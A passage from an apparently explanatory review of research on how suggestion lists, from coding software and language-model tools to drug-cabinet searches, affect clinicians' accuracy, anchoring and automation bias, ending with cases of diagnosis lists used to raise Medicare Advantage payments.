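The prediction sets kept their high coverage on these pictures, but only by becoming very long. With 91 labels on the screen, people were no more accurate than those who had no suggestions. A long set may still be useful as a signal for software to show a message that it has no good short list and open the search box, instead of showing a clinician dozens of codes. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest withholding predictions for some of the hardest cases.

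Coverage in this experiment was also high partly because of the choice of pictures. The distortions broke the assumption that new cases resemble old ones, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. Zhang and colleagues found coverage of around 80% in other selections of distorted pictures, below their target of 95%. Coverage could fall similarly if a hospital starts using a model on notes from a new department.

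Neither kind of list saved time. Participants took about 20 minutes on average to label all 16 pictures, and those shown ten suggestions or a prediction set took slightly longer than those shown one suggestion or none. One likely reason is that the search box completed labels as people typed, so someone who recognised a picture could find its label quickly without a list, as a clinician can with good type-ahead search for codes.

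People's opinions were a poor guide to which format worked best. Zhang's participants said they would pay an average of $1.70 for one suggestion, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a prediction set. The suggestions had raised their earnings by about half those amounts, and the prediction sets had raised them most. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment also rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although only the reasoning clearly improved their accuracy.

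Another way to handle length is to require people to choose from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez which suggests that, with a well-calibrated model, people do better when they must pick from the prediction set than when they can choose any of 16 labels. The restriction stops people from rejecting a good set for a worse answer of their own. In coding, it would also guarantee an error whenever the right code is missing from the set, even if the clinician knows that code.

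Neither Cresswell's nor Zhang's participants were clinicians, and labelling a picture is a simpler task than coding a record. Their results are most relevant to coding a phrase that has one right code, where extra suggestions are mostly similar but wrong. A list for a whole note can remind the clinician of a second condition, and cutting it to one high-confidence suggestion would remove that reminder.

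### The order of the items

The order of a list may matter as much as its length, but none of these three experiments varied the order. Spitzer's radiologists often followed a wrong first item, but that item was first because the model ranked it most likely, and it came with its own justification. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the item's position from the effect of how convincing it was.

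In Barcelona, clinicians chose the first suggestion most often, but the usage figures don't show why. Clinicians may have favoured the top of the list, or the model may have put the right concept there most of the time.

Cresswell and colleagues did not show people which of the suggested labels the model considered most likely. People with three suggestions still chose one of them 94 to 99% of the time, slightly more often than the lists contained the right answer. People can therefore rely heavily on an unranked list, although a ranking could affect which item they pick.

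Researchers could measure how a code's position in the list affects coding by showing different clinicians the same five codes in different orders. A useful version would use notes that support a specific heart failure code, and list the unspecified code above it for some clinicians and below it for others.

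## Experiments on when the list appears and what the clinician does first

Software can show the same list at the start of a visit, while the clinician is writing the note, or after the clinician has entered a code. Clinicians who see the list early may anchor on its suggestions, but a late list may change nothing because they have already anchored on their own answer.

Making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the list protects them from a bad list, but it also makes them less likely to change their minds when the list is good. Nearly all the experiments on this question used diagnoses, not codes.

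### Suggestions before the first question

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs read a short description of each patient and then requested any further information they wanted. One group saw no list of possible diagnoses. A second saw a list before requesting any information. A third saw a list only after entering a diagnosis and a plan, and could then request more information or change their answer.

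GPs with the early list got 69% of the diagnoses right, compared with 63% for those without a list. That is one more correct diagnosis for about every 17 patients. GPs with the late list got 65% right, which was not reliably different from the result without a list.

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with 150 doctors in Greece. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.67 times as high with the early list as with none. In both countries, doctors who saw the late list rarely changed their diagnosis.

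These results support early lists over no list more strongly than they support early lists over late ones. In the English trial, the ranges of uncertainty for the early and late lists overlap. The lists also differed in content, because the late one left out diagnoses that the GP's questions had already made unlikely.

The early list always contained the right diagnosis, so the trial could not measure the harm done by a list that lacks it. If that harm were 8 points, as in Harada's first trial, a list that gains 6 points when it contains the right diagnosis would need to contain it about 57% of the time to break even. A list is less likely to contain the right diagnosis early in a visit, when the software knows only the patient's background and main complaint. The lists in the English trial averaged 17 diagnoses. A list of five codes based on the reason for a visit would probably miss the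 right one more often than a list of five based on the finished note.

### An early list that also collected codes

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested the early list more realistically in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* by building it into a commercial record system. Thirty-four GPs each used their usual system to see six actors playing patients and, on another day, used the new tool to see six more. When the GP entered the reason for the visit, the tool displayed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses. The GP could click on a diagnosis to see its typical symptoms and signs and mark them as present or absent.

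The GPs' working diagnosis was right in 58.3% of consultations with the tool and 49.5% without it. They always used the tool in the second session, but their accuracy did not reliably improve within either session, so practice probably explains little of the gain.

This experiment also came closest to testing coding. GPs coded an average of 12.35 symptoms and signs with the tool and 1.64 without it, or about 7.5 times as many, although the paper's discussion gives the ratio as 12.

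The timing of the list may not be the main reason for this result. Without the tool, 73.5% of the GPs recorded information only at the end of the consultation, whereas the tool required them to code findings as they went along, because the list updated only when they coded something. The tick-boxes made this easy. The trial counted coded items but did not measure how many were correct or test whether GPs chose better codes for the diagnosis itself.

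### Late lists that did help

A Canadian experiment found less reason to prefer an early list. *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) tested Isabel, the program from the Swiss emergency trial, with 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising doctors. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, each person worked on 16 cases. Half the participants could use Isabel after reading only the main complaint, and the other half once they had all the information.

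Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2021) reports that Isabel led people to consider more diagnoses and made a correct diagnosis more likely, whether they used it early or later. The researchers had predicted that early use would help most.

The English and Canadian late groups may have differed in what they knew. The English GPs chose their own questions, so those who had not thought of a disease had probably not asked about it and would have had little evidence for it when a late reminder appeared. The Canadian participants had all the facts when they saw the late list. When a clinician codes from a finished note, a late list can still point out a condition that the note mentions, but not one that the clinician never asked about.

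*Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* also found some benefit from late suggestions. When participants consulted Isabel after answering on their own, they added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 attempts at a case (12.5%), but they dropped an important test from their plan in 44 attempts.

A list that appears late also helps only if doctors open it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a hospital trial in which junior doctors sought and read Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time. Most of the London clinicians with access to MiADE never used it.

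### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors suggestions before and after they gave their own answers, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference, then saw the model's answer and could revise their own. In both groups, the model could also produce a comparison showing where its answer differed from the doctor's.

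Graders scored each case on a 19-point scale that covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| How doctors worked | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then the model's | 82% |
| Model's answer first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-percentage-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 16. This part of the scale was worth four points, so the gap is about a third of a point per case.

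One reason may be that the model scored higher than doctors working without it. Anything that makes doctors rely more on such a model should raise their average score, even if it also makes them accept more of its mistakes. The order that worked best here could do worse with a weaker model.

The 75% comes from the answers that one group of doctors gave before seeing the model's, so some of their improvement could come from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues also compared these first answers with the later ones to find where doctors had changed for the worse. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). The doctors who saw the model's answer first had no earlier answer to compare, so the researchers could not count how often the model misled them.

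The second opinion was also less independent than it seemed, because doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and these sometimes influenced the model's output despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the input included them, compared with 3% when it did not.

Software that suggests codes from a finished note is also unlikely to make the clinician reconsider the diagnosis, because the note already contains the clinician's conclusion. If that conclusion is heart failure, the software will mostly suggest heart failure codes. The list can still help the clinician correct the choice of code.

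### Asking whether the answer is on the list

A less demanding safeguard is to show the list straight away but ask the clinician to judge it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 Japanese physicians and the software from Harada's earlier trial. All the physicians saw 20 written cases, each with a list of ten suggested diagnoses, and half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

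The question did not help. Physicians who had to answer it got 41.5% of the cases right, compared with 46% for the others. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of 4.

The physicians were poor at noticing when the list had failed:

| Right diagnosis | Said it was on the list | Said it was not |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the list | 87 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 64 | 36 |

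Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of the cases correctly when they judged the list correctly, and 20.8% when they misjudged it. This doesn't show that judging the list better would improve their diagnoses, because someone who recognises a disease can both name it and see whether it is on the list.

The question may even have led physicians to trust the lists too much. Physicians who had judged the lists were asked afterwards how accurate they expected them to be, and their typical answer was 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. The true figure was 50%. With ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

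A similar question might work better for codes. Judging by how often they went on to search, people given Levy's weakened list noticed a missing answer about twice as often as these physicians did. Levy's participants usually knew what they were looking for, while the physicians were still trying to work out the answer.

### Answers before and after a suggestion

Researchers can tell whether a suggestion caused a wrong answer by recording answers before and after the suggestion appears. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the same images, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen.

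Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one type of DNA test needs at least 25%. Suppose the true figure is 20%. An expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the expert then changes to 29%. The expert has moved 9 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, giving it a weight of 0.45, which the researchers use to measure anchoring on the AI. The second estimate is also above 25%, so they count the change as automation bias, meaning a right answer that became wrong after wrong advice.

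If the AI's suggestion had been 30% instead, the same weight would have moved the expert's estimate to 24.5%, which is still on the correct side of the threshold. A suggestion can therefore influence people equally in two cases but cause an error in only one.

On average, the experts weighted the AI's figure at 0.44 and their own first estimate at 0.55. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and a wrong answer to a right one in 29. Their estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

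The 7% understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 assessments include many where its advice was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some experts might have changed a right answer to a wrong one anyway. Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half is sensible if it is as good as the expert's own. It is more worrying that experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was inaccurate, although less far than when it was accurate.

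Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Time pressure raised the weight on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. The harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. With so few cases, a few unusual images could account for much of that increase.

A clinician cannot choose a midpoint between two codes, so a coding experiment would have to count how often clinicians change their answers. Giving up a right code for a wrong suggestion would be a sign of automation bias, and keeping a wrong code when the right one is on the list would be a sign of anchoring. In Bentegeac's trial, the kidney specialists kept wrong answers far more often than they gave up right ones.

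### After a run of right or wrong suggestions

People might become less careful after a series of good suggestions and more careful after a series of bad ones. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 38 Dutch internal medicine residents. Each resident read eight cases, each with one suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half saw four right suggestions and then four wrong ones, while the others saw the wrong ones first.

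Whether the right or wrong suggestions came first made no reliable difference. Judging by the average scores, residents accepted 37% of the wrong suggestions when the right ones came first and 46% when the wrong ones came first. The researchers had expected the opposite. Residents accepted about 80% of the right suggestions in either order.

Judging from the scores, residents still accepted about 41% of the wrong suggestions overall, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as 52%. In a pilot study, 15 other participants had diagnosed the same four cases correctly 82% of the time without any suggestion.

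This is only weak evidence against the idea that clinicians check less as a model improves, because there were only four cases and nobody told the residents whether each suggestion had been right. Levy's participants, by contrast, had practised with feedback. The Dutch result does suggest that occasional wrong suggestions will not by themselves make people more careful. If a hospital planted wrong suggestions as a test, as Levy and colleagues proposed, alerting users who accepted them would probably matter more than the errors themselves.

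### The time these safeguards take

| Safeguard | Effect on time | Tested on coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Early list, online cases (Kostopoulou and colleagues) | No reliable difference, though the list stayed up for at least 20 seconds | No |
| Early list, actors as patients (Kostopoulou and colleagues) | 14.4 minutes with the tool, 13.7 without; could be chance | Only the number of coded symptoms and signs |
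| Own answer before the model's (Everett and colleagues) | 688 seconds, against 631 with the model first; could be chance | No |
| Judging whether the list holds the answer (Sakamoto and colleagues) | Not measured; everyone had three minutes per case | No |
| Recording an answer before and after (Rosbach and colleagues) | Not measured, but people do the task twice | No |

In Everett's trial, the extra time for answering first rose to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. This larger difference was statistically significant, but all six came from the same group, so leaving them out weakens the randomised comparison.

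*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on the same trade-off. Making people decide before they see a recommendation can make them less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong, and users find such systems less useful. In one experiment, non-experts under time pressure who saw the advice first answered faster than those who decided first, and about as accurately.

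Mastrianni and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 35 trauma clinicians decided whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The display summarised the patient's information as it came in and gave a recommendation only at the end. The clinicians made more correct decisions with the display than without it, and took no longer. Many had already formed a view by the time the recommendation appeared, so they could use it as a check without having to record an answer first.

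Requiring clinicians to find a code before seeing the list would defeat much of the list's purpose. In the earlier time model, coding this way takes 24 seconds, compared with 20 without a list and 8 with careful use of one. Writing the diagnosis in the note is a quicker way to commit to it, and clinicians usually do that anyway.

Asking clinicians whether the right code is on the list would take less time. Suppose the question takes 2 seconds and stops every clinician from accepting a code that is close but wrong. In the example where 5% of codes were wrong, 100 codes would take 200 more seconds for the questions and 100 more for five extra searches, or one minute for each wrong code avoided. If clinicians noticed only sometimes that the right code was missing, avoiding each error would take longer.

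The evidence that other safeguards help with coding is no stronger. Levy's confidence flags did not help people label clinical notes, and Spitzer's team tested step-by-step reasoning only on diagnoses.

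## Evidence from routine care on wrong picks and anchoring

In the experiments described so far, a wrong pick could rarely hurt a patient, and nobody earned more by adding a diagnosis. In routine care, wrong picks can harm patients and added diagnoses can increase payments. But studies of routine care seldom have a comparison group, so it is harder to tell what effect a list had.

### Two letters typed into a drug cabinet

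One well-documented death followed a wrong pick from a short search list. The list showed drugs rather than codes, and no AI was involved.

On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old woman recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was waiting for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed (midazolam). A nurse went to get it from an automated dispensing cabinet, which releases drugs that staff select on a screen, but took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient's heart stopped, and she died early the next morning.

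Federal inspectors investigated in autumn 2018 for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) gives their findings and the hospital's response. A pharmacist had approved the order at 2:49 pm, which made the sedative available under the patient's name, but the nurse told the inspectors that it did not appear there. The nurse then used the override, which is meant for emergencies and releases a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. The nurse typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list.

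The cabinet searched generic names by default, so Versed, a brand name, was not on the list. In the terms used for code lists, the search failed to cover the right answer, and the nurse made a commission error by accepting the top item.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Vecuronium, unlike Versed, is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning about paralysis. The nurse, who had been talking to a trainee during the search, read the mixing instructions but did not recheck the name. The radiology department did not yet have barcode scanners for checking drugs.

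The nurse left after giving the injection. Technicians could see the patient on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. An emergency team was called at 3:29 pm, half an hour after the drug was taken from the cabinet.

The hospital said a staff member had bypassed multiple safety mechanisms, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, put more weight on the system, arguing in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that the same type of error could happen anywhere because of weaknesses common in hospitals. Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide, which ISMP opposed, and later obtained a criminal conviction.

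The hospital stopped staff from taking vecuronium by override. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the override list because emergency teams need it quickly. Its plan of correction also tightened the rules on monitoring patients during transport and after they receive high-risk drugs.

The case shows that a trained professional can accept the first item on a list that lacks the right one, even when the stakes are high and there are several signs of a mistake. A single case cannot show how often this happens. The list was also much cruder than a model's suggestions, because it matched two letters and used no information about the patient. Software that used the doctor's order to rank the drugs would have put the sedative first. The harm also differs, because the wrong drug can stop a patient's breathing, while a wrong code, if it does harm, usually does so later, through someone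 who relies on the record.

### Asking for more letters

Since 2019, ISMP has advised hospitals to require at least the first five letters of a drug's name in override searches. Three letters would have excluded vecuronium here, since Versed begins with "VER". If the cabinet still searched only generic names, the nurse might have seen an empty list, which is harder to mistake for a correct result.

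According to ISMP's *Call to Action* (2024), the two main cabinet makers added the option in 2019 and 2022, but hospitals have to configure it themselves. AORN (2022), an association of operating-room nurses, reported that one major maker's cabinets came with the option switched off. A Detroit nurse told KFF Health News that the rule made getting drugs out more of a hassle but seemed safer.

Longer searches also cause problems, because people misspell names, or forget the rule and fail to find a drug in an emergency. Even five letters are not always enough. In an analysis of real hospital drug lists cited by ISMP, the two most similar names among the high-risk drugs on each list shared between three and ten opening letters, most often six. ISMP now wants software to require more letters until only one name is left. It also wants hospitals to make staff confirm why they need certain drugs,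 for example by stating whether the patient is on a ventilator before they take out a paralysing drug.

Requiring clinicians to type more letters would help less with codes, because a clinician who types "heart failure" in full still sees both the vague code and the specific one. Asking for a relevant fact, such as what the heart scan showed, would help more in choosing between them.

### How often people pick the wrong line

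Similar mistakes occur when doctors prescribe on a computer. In *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, pharmacy staff described doctors who had ordered the drug next to the intended one on the menu. One ordered methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, instead of methotrimeprazine, an antipsychotic. Another ordered ethamsylate, a treatment for bleeding, instead of ethambutol, which treats tuberculosis. The staff thought these mistakes very unlikely with handwritten prescriptions, because the drugs are so different. The names in each pair share at least their first five letters, so a search on those letters would have shown both drugs.

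In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 people interviewed mentioned wrong picks from drop-down lists. Some said that when they typed a few letters, the system suggested a drug that was easy to select by mistake. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, 46 of 237 reports of electronic prescribing errors concerned drop-down menus.

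Wrong picks look rare in counts based on incident reports. Schiff, Amato and colleagues (2015), in *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors*, used a national American database of 1.04 million medication errors from 2003 to 2010. Staff had linked 63,040 of these to computerised ordering. The researchers reviewed 10,060 of those reports and found 302, or 3%, in which someone had ordered the wrong drug. Missing or incorrect directions were about seven times as common. The researchers mention menu errors as a cause, but not among the 25 most frequent causes.

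Such reports probably miss most wrong picks, because a person who selects the wrong line often does not notice. The reports also tend to lack detail. Schiff and colleagues could not tell what caused the error in more than half of the reports they reviewed, and *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* assigned a cause in only 31% of cases.

Audits of the prescriptions themselves find far more. In hospitals that used two commercial prescribing systems, auditors traced 493 of 1,164 prescribing errors to the system. Of these, 43% were selection errors, or about 34 for every 100 admissions. The auditors found evidence that someone had already noticed the error in only 13% of the system-related cases. Half of the 493 errors concerned the timing or strength of a drug, so many selection errors are probably less dramatic than picking the wrong drug.

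Software does not reliably stop bad orders later, either. Schiff and colleagues asked experienced users to enter 375 orders with known errors into 13 ordering systems. The users were able to enter 298 of them, about 200 with little or no extra effort and no warning.

Even so, menus are part of systems that seem to prevent more errors than they cause. According to *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals*, a review of earlier studies, the odds of a prescribing error were typically 60% lower with basic electronic prescribing than on paper. Selection errors were among the most common errors that remained. A list of codes could likewise improve records overall while adding a kind of mistake that people rarely made before.

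### A recorded label as an anchor

A wrong or incomplete entry can also influence the next person who reads it. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal.

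Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. It usually mentioned only symptoms, such as "shortness of breath", but in 4.1% of visits it also named heart failure. Ly and colleagues compared the two groups after adjusting for known risk factors for clots, the severity of the heart failure and differences between doctors.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
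|---|---:|---:|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot when the visit reason named heart failure, and those who did test took 15.5 minutes longer to do so. Yet about the same share of patients with and without that label were found to have a clot within 30 days. Ly and colleagues conclude that the label did not identify patients at lower risk, and that doctors who saw it found some clots later than they otherwise would have.

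A label could have this effect because it gives the doctor an explanation before the examination begins. Swollen ankles and a history of heart trouble then seem to confirm it, and the doctor has less reason to ask what else might be wrong. The label was also true, since every patient had heart failure, but it did not establish whether heart failure had caused the breathlessness that day.

The evidence for less testing is much stronger than the evidence for missed clots. Only about 4,400 visits had the label, and before adjustment 0.05% of them, or about two patients, led to a clot diagnosis in the emergency department. At the other group's rate, there would have been about eleven. The 30-day figures are also compatible with patients with the label having about a fifth less risk, which would justify a little less testing but not a third less.

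The patient, rather than the nurse's entry, may have influenced the doctor, since a patient who told the nurse "my heart failure is acting up" probably told the doctor the same thing. Nurses may also have known things that the data did not capture, such as a patient's repeated visits with the same problem. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that the classic anchoring experiments avoid this difficulty by using uninformative anchors, such as random numbers. A mention of heart failure is relevant information, so it is reasonable for doctors to give it some weight. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

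Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. If a tool like the Boston triage list of presenting problems ranks "heart failure" above "shortness of breath", the more specific entry may be more useful to a researcher but riskier for the patient. Once the doctor has made a diagnosis, the specific code is better for both.

### A chatbot's suggestions in busy clinics

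A randomised trial in China found no sign that a chatbot's suggestions had changed what doctors wrote. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist. It then writes the specialist a report with one to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients used PreA, with or without help from staff. For the others, the specialist saw a report that gave only the patient's age and sex.

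Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report. Consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias and anchoring by training a program to tell whether a doctor's note came from a consultation with PreA. They used 576 notes from consultations with PreA and 300 from consultations without it. The program's F1 score was 0.57. Guessing by coin toss would score about the same, because about two-thirds of the notes came from the PreA groups. The researchers also found no reliable difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments per patient. They regard the program's failure to separate the notes as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

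The test could easily have missed a smaller effect, even one as serious as wrong diagnoses in 5% of notes. If the suggestions had changed 5% of the notes so clearly that the program recognised every one of them, while it guessed at the rest, its score would have risen from 0.57 to about 0.59. That would barely have counted as a difference, because the researchers had decided in advance that the score had to rise by more than 0.02.

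Counting diagnoses has a similar weakness, because a doctor who replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one still records one diagnosis. Harada's list, for example, changed which diagnoses physicians wrote but not how many. Tao and colleagues did not compare which diagnoses doctors recorded in each group, or check them against what the patients turned out to have.

They did compare PreA's reports with the notes of doctors who had seen the reports. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and conflicted in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the doctor had not recorded a diagnosis. High agreement could mean that doctors followed PreA or that both reached the same obvious conclusion. Generating hidden reports for the control group, as Wright and colleagues did with their prompts, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The doctors' own answers suggest some influence, since 63 of the 72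 who found PreA useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

The trial was also designed to make copying difficult. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone, so they had to type anything they wanted to use. With a code list, one click puts the suggestion in the record. The result is therefore encouraging for brief reports that doctors read before a consultation, but it provides little evidence about lists they can click.

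### Lists that raise payments

Nobody benefited from the mistakes in these cases, but someone can when payment depends on diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled Americans, and the government pays them more for patients whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. A long-term condition counts toward payment only if a clinician documents it again each year, so insurers have a legitimate reason to remind doctors of known illnesses. But insurers also gain if doctors record illnesses that patients do not have.

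In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims by the US Department of Justice. The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted for payment and pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later. It also alleged that Kaiser linked bonuses to the results. Kaiser did not admit wrongdoing and said the dispute was about how to interpret documentation rules, not the quality of care.

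Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York, agreed in December 2024 to pay up to $98 million over similar allegations. The allegations concerned a subsidiary that searched records and asked doctors to support additional diagnoses after visits. Independent Health also settled without admitting wrongdoing, so neither case produced a court finding on how many of the diagnoses were false.

The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, gave doctors who worked for it lists of possible diagnoses before they saw patients. Doctors said that software made them address the suggestions before moving on, and some said that many suggestions were irrelevant or wrong. UnitedHealth responded that its practices lead to more accurate diagnoses and better care.

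Unlike the lists in the experiments, a list built to find missed payments contains items that its owner chose for their effect on payment. Training a model to predict the right code does not favor expensive codes. A missed-payment list leaves out conditions that do not affect payment, however important they are to the patient, and it does not flag diagnoses that should be deleted.

Extra diagnoses do not always lead to care. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in October 2024 that insurers had received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments and related chart reviews, and not in any other record of a visit, test or treatment that year. Either many of these diagnoses were wrong, or patients were not getting treatment for real illnesses.

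### Codes from AI note-taking tools

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note, and some also suggest diagnosis codes. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported that after it adopted one such tool, Abridge, clinicians documented 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that affect Medicare payments.

A rise like this could be a real improvement, because doctors often discuss a condition without coding it, and software that processes the whole conversation can catch what they leave out. But the tool could also record an old illness mentioned in passing as a current diagnosis. Other changes may also have contributed to the rise, as in the MiADE study.

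Checking the codes against the finished note would not show whether they are correct, because the same software drafted the note. If it transcribed the patient's words incorrectly or overstated a condition, the note and the code would match but both be wrong. A better check would have reviewers compare the codes with a recording of the visit and earlier test results, without knowing which codes the software had suggested.

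A record can gain codes and become less accurate. Suppose 20 of a clinic's patients have heart failure. The records list 16 of them, along with 4 patients who don't have it. A list designed to raise payments then prompts doctors to add the 4 missing patients and 3 more who don't have the disease. Completeness rises from 80% to 100%, but the share of heart failure codes that are right falls from 80% to 74%. The 4 old mistakes remain, since removing them would lower the clinic's income. A researcher counting codes would have found the true number of patients, 20, before the change because the errors cancelled out, but would find 27 afterwards.
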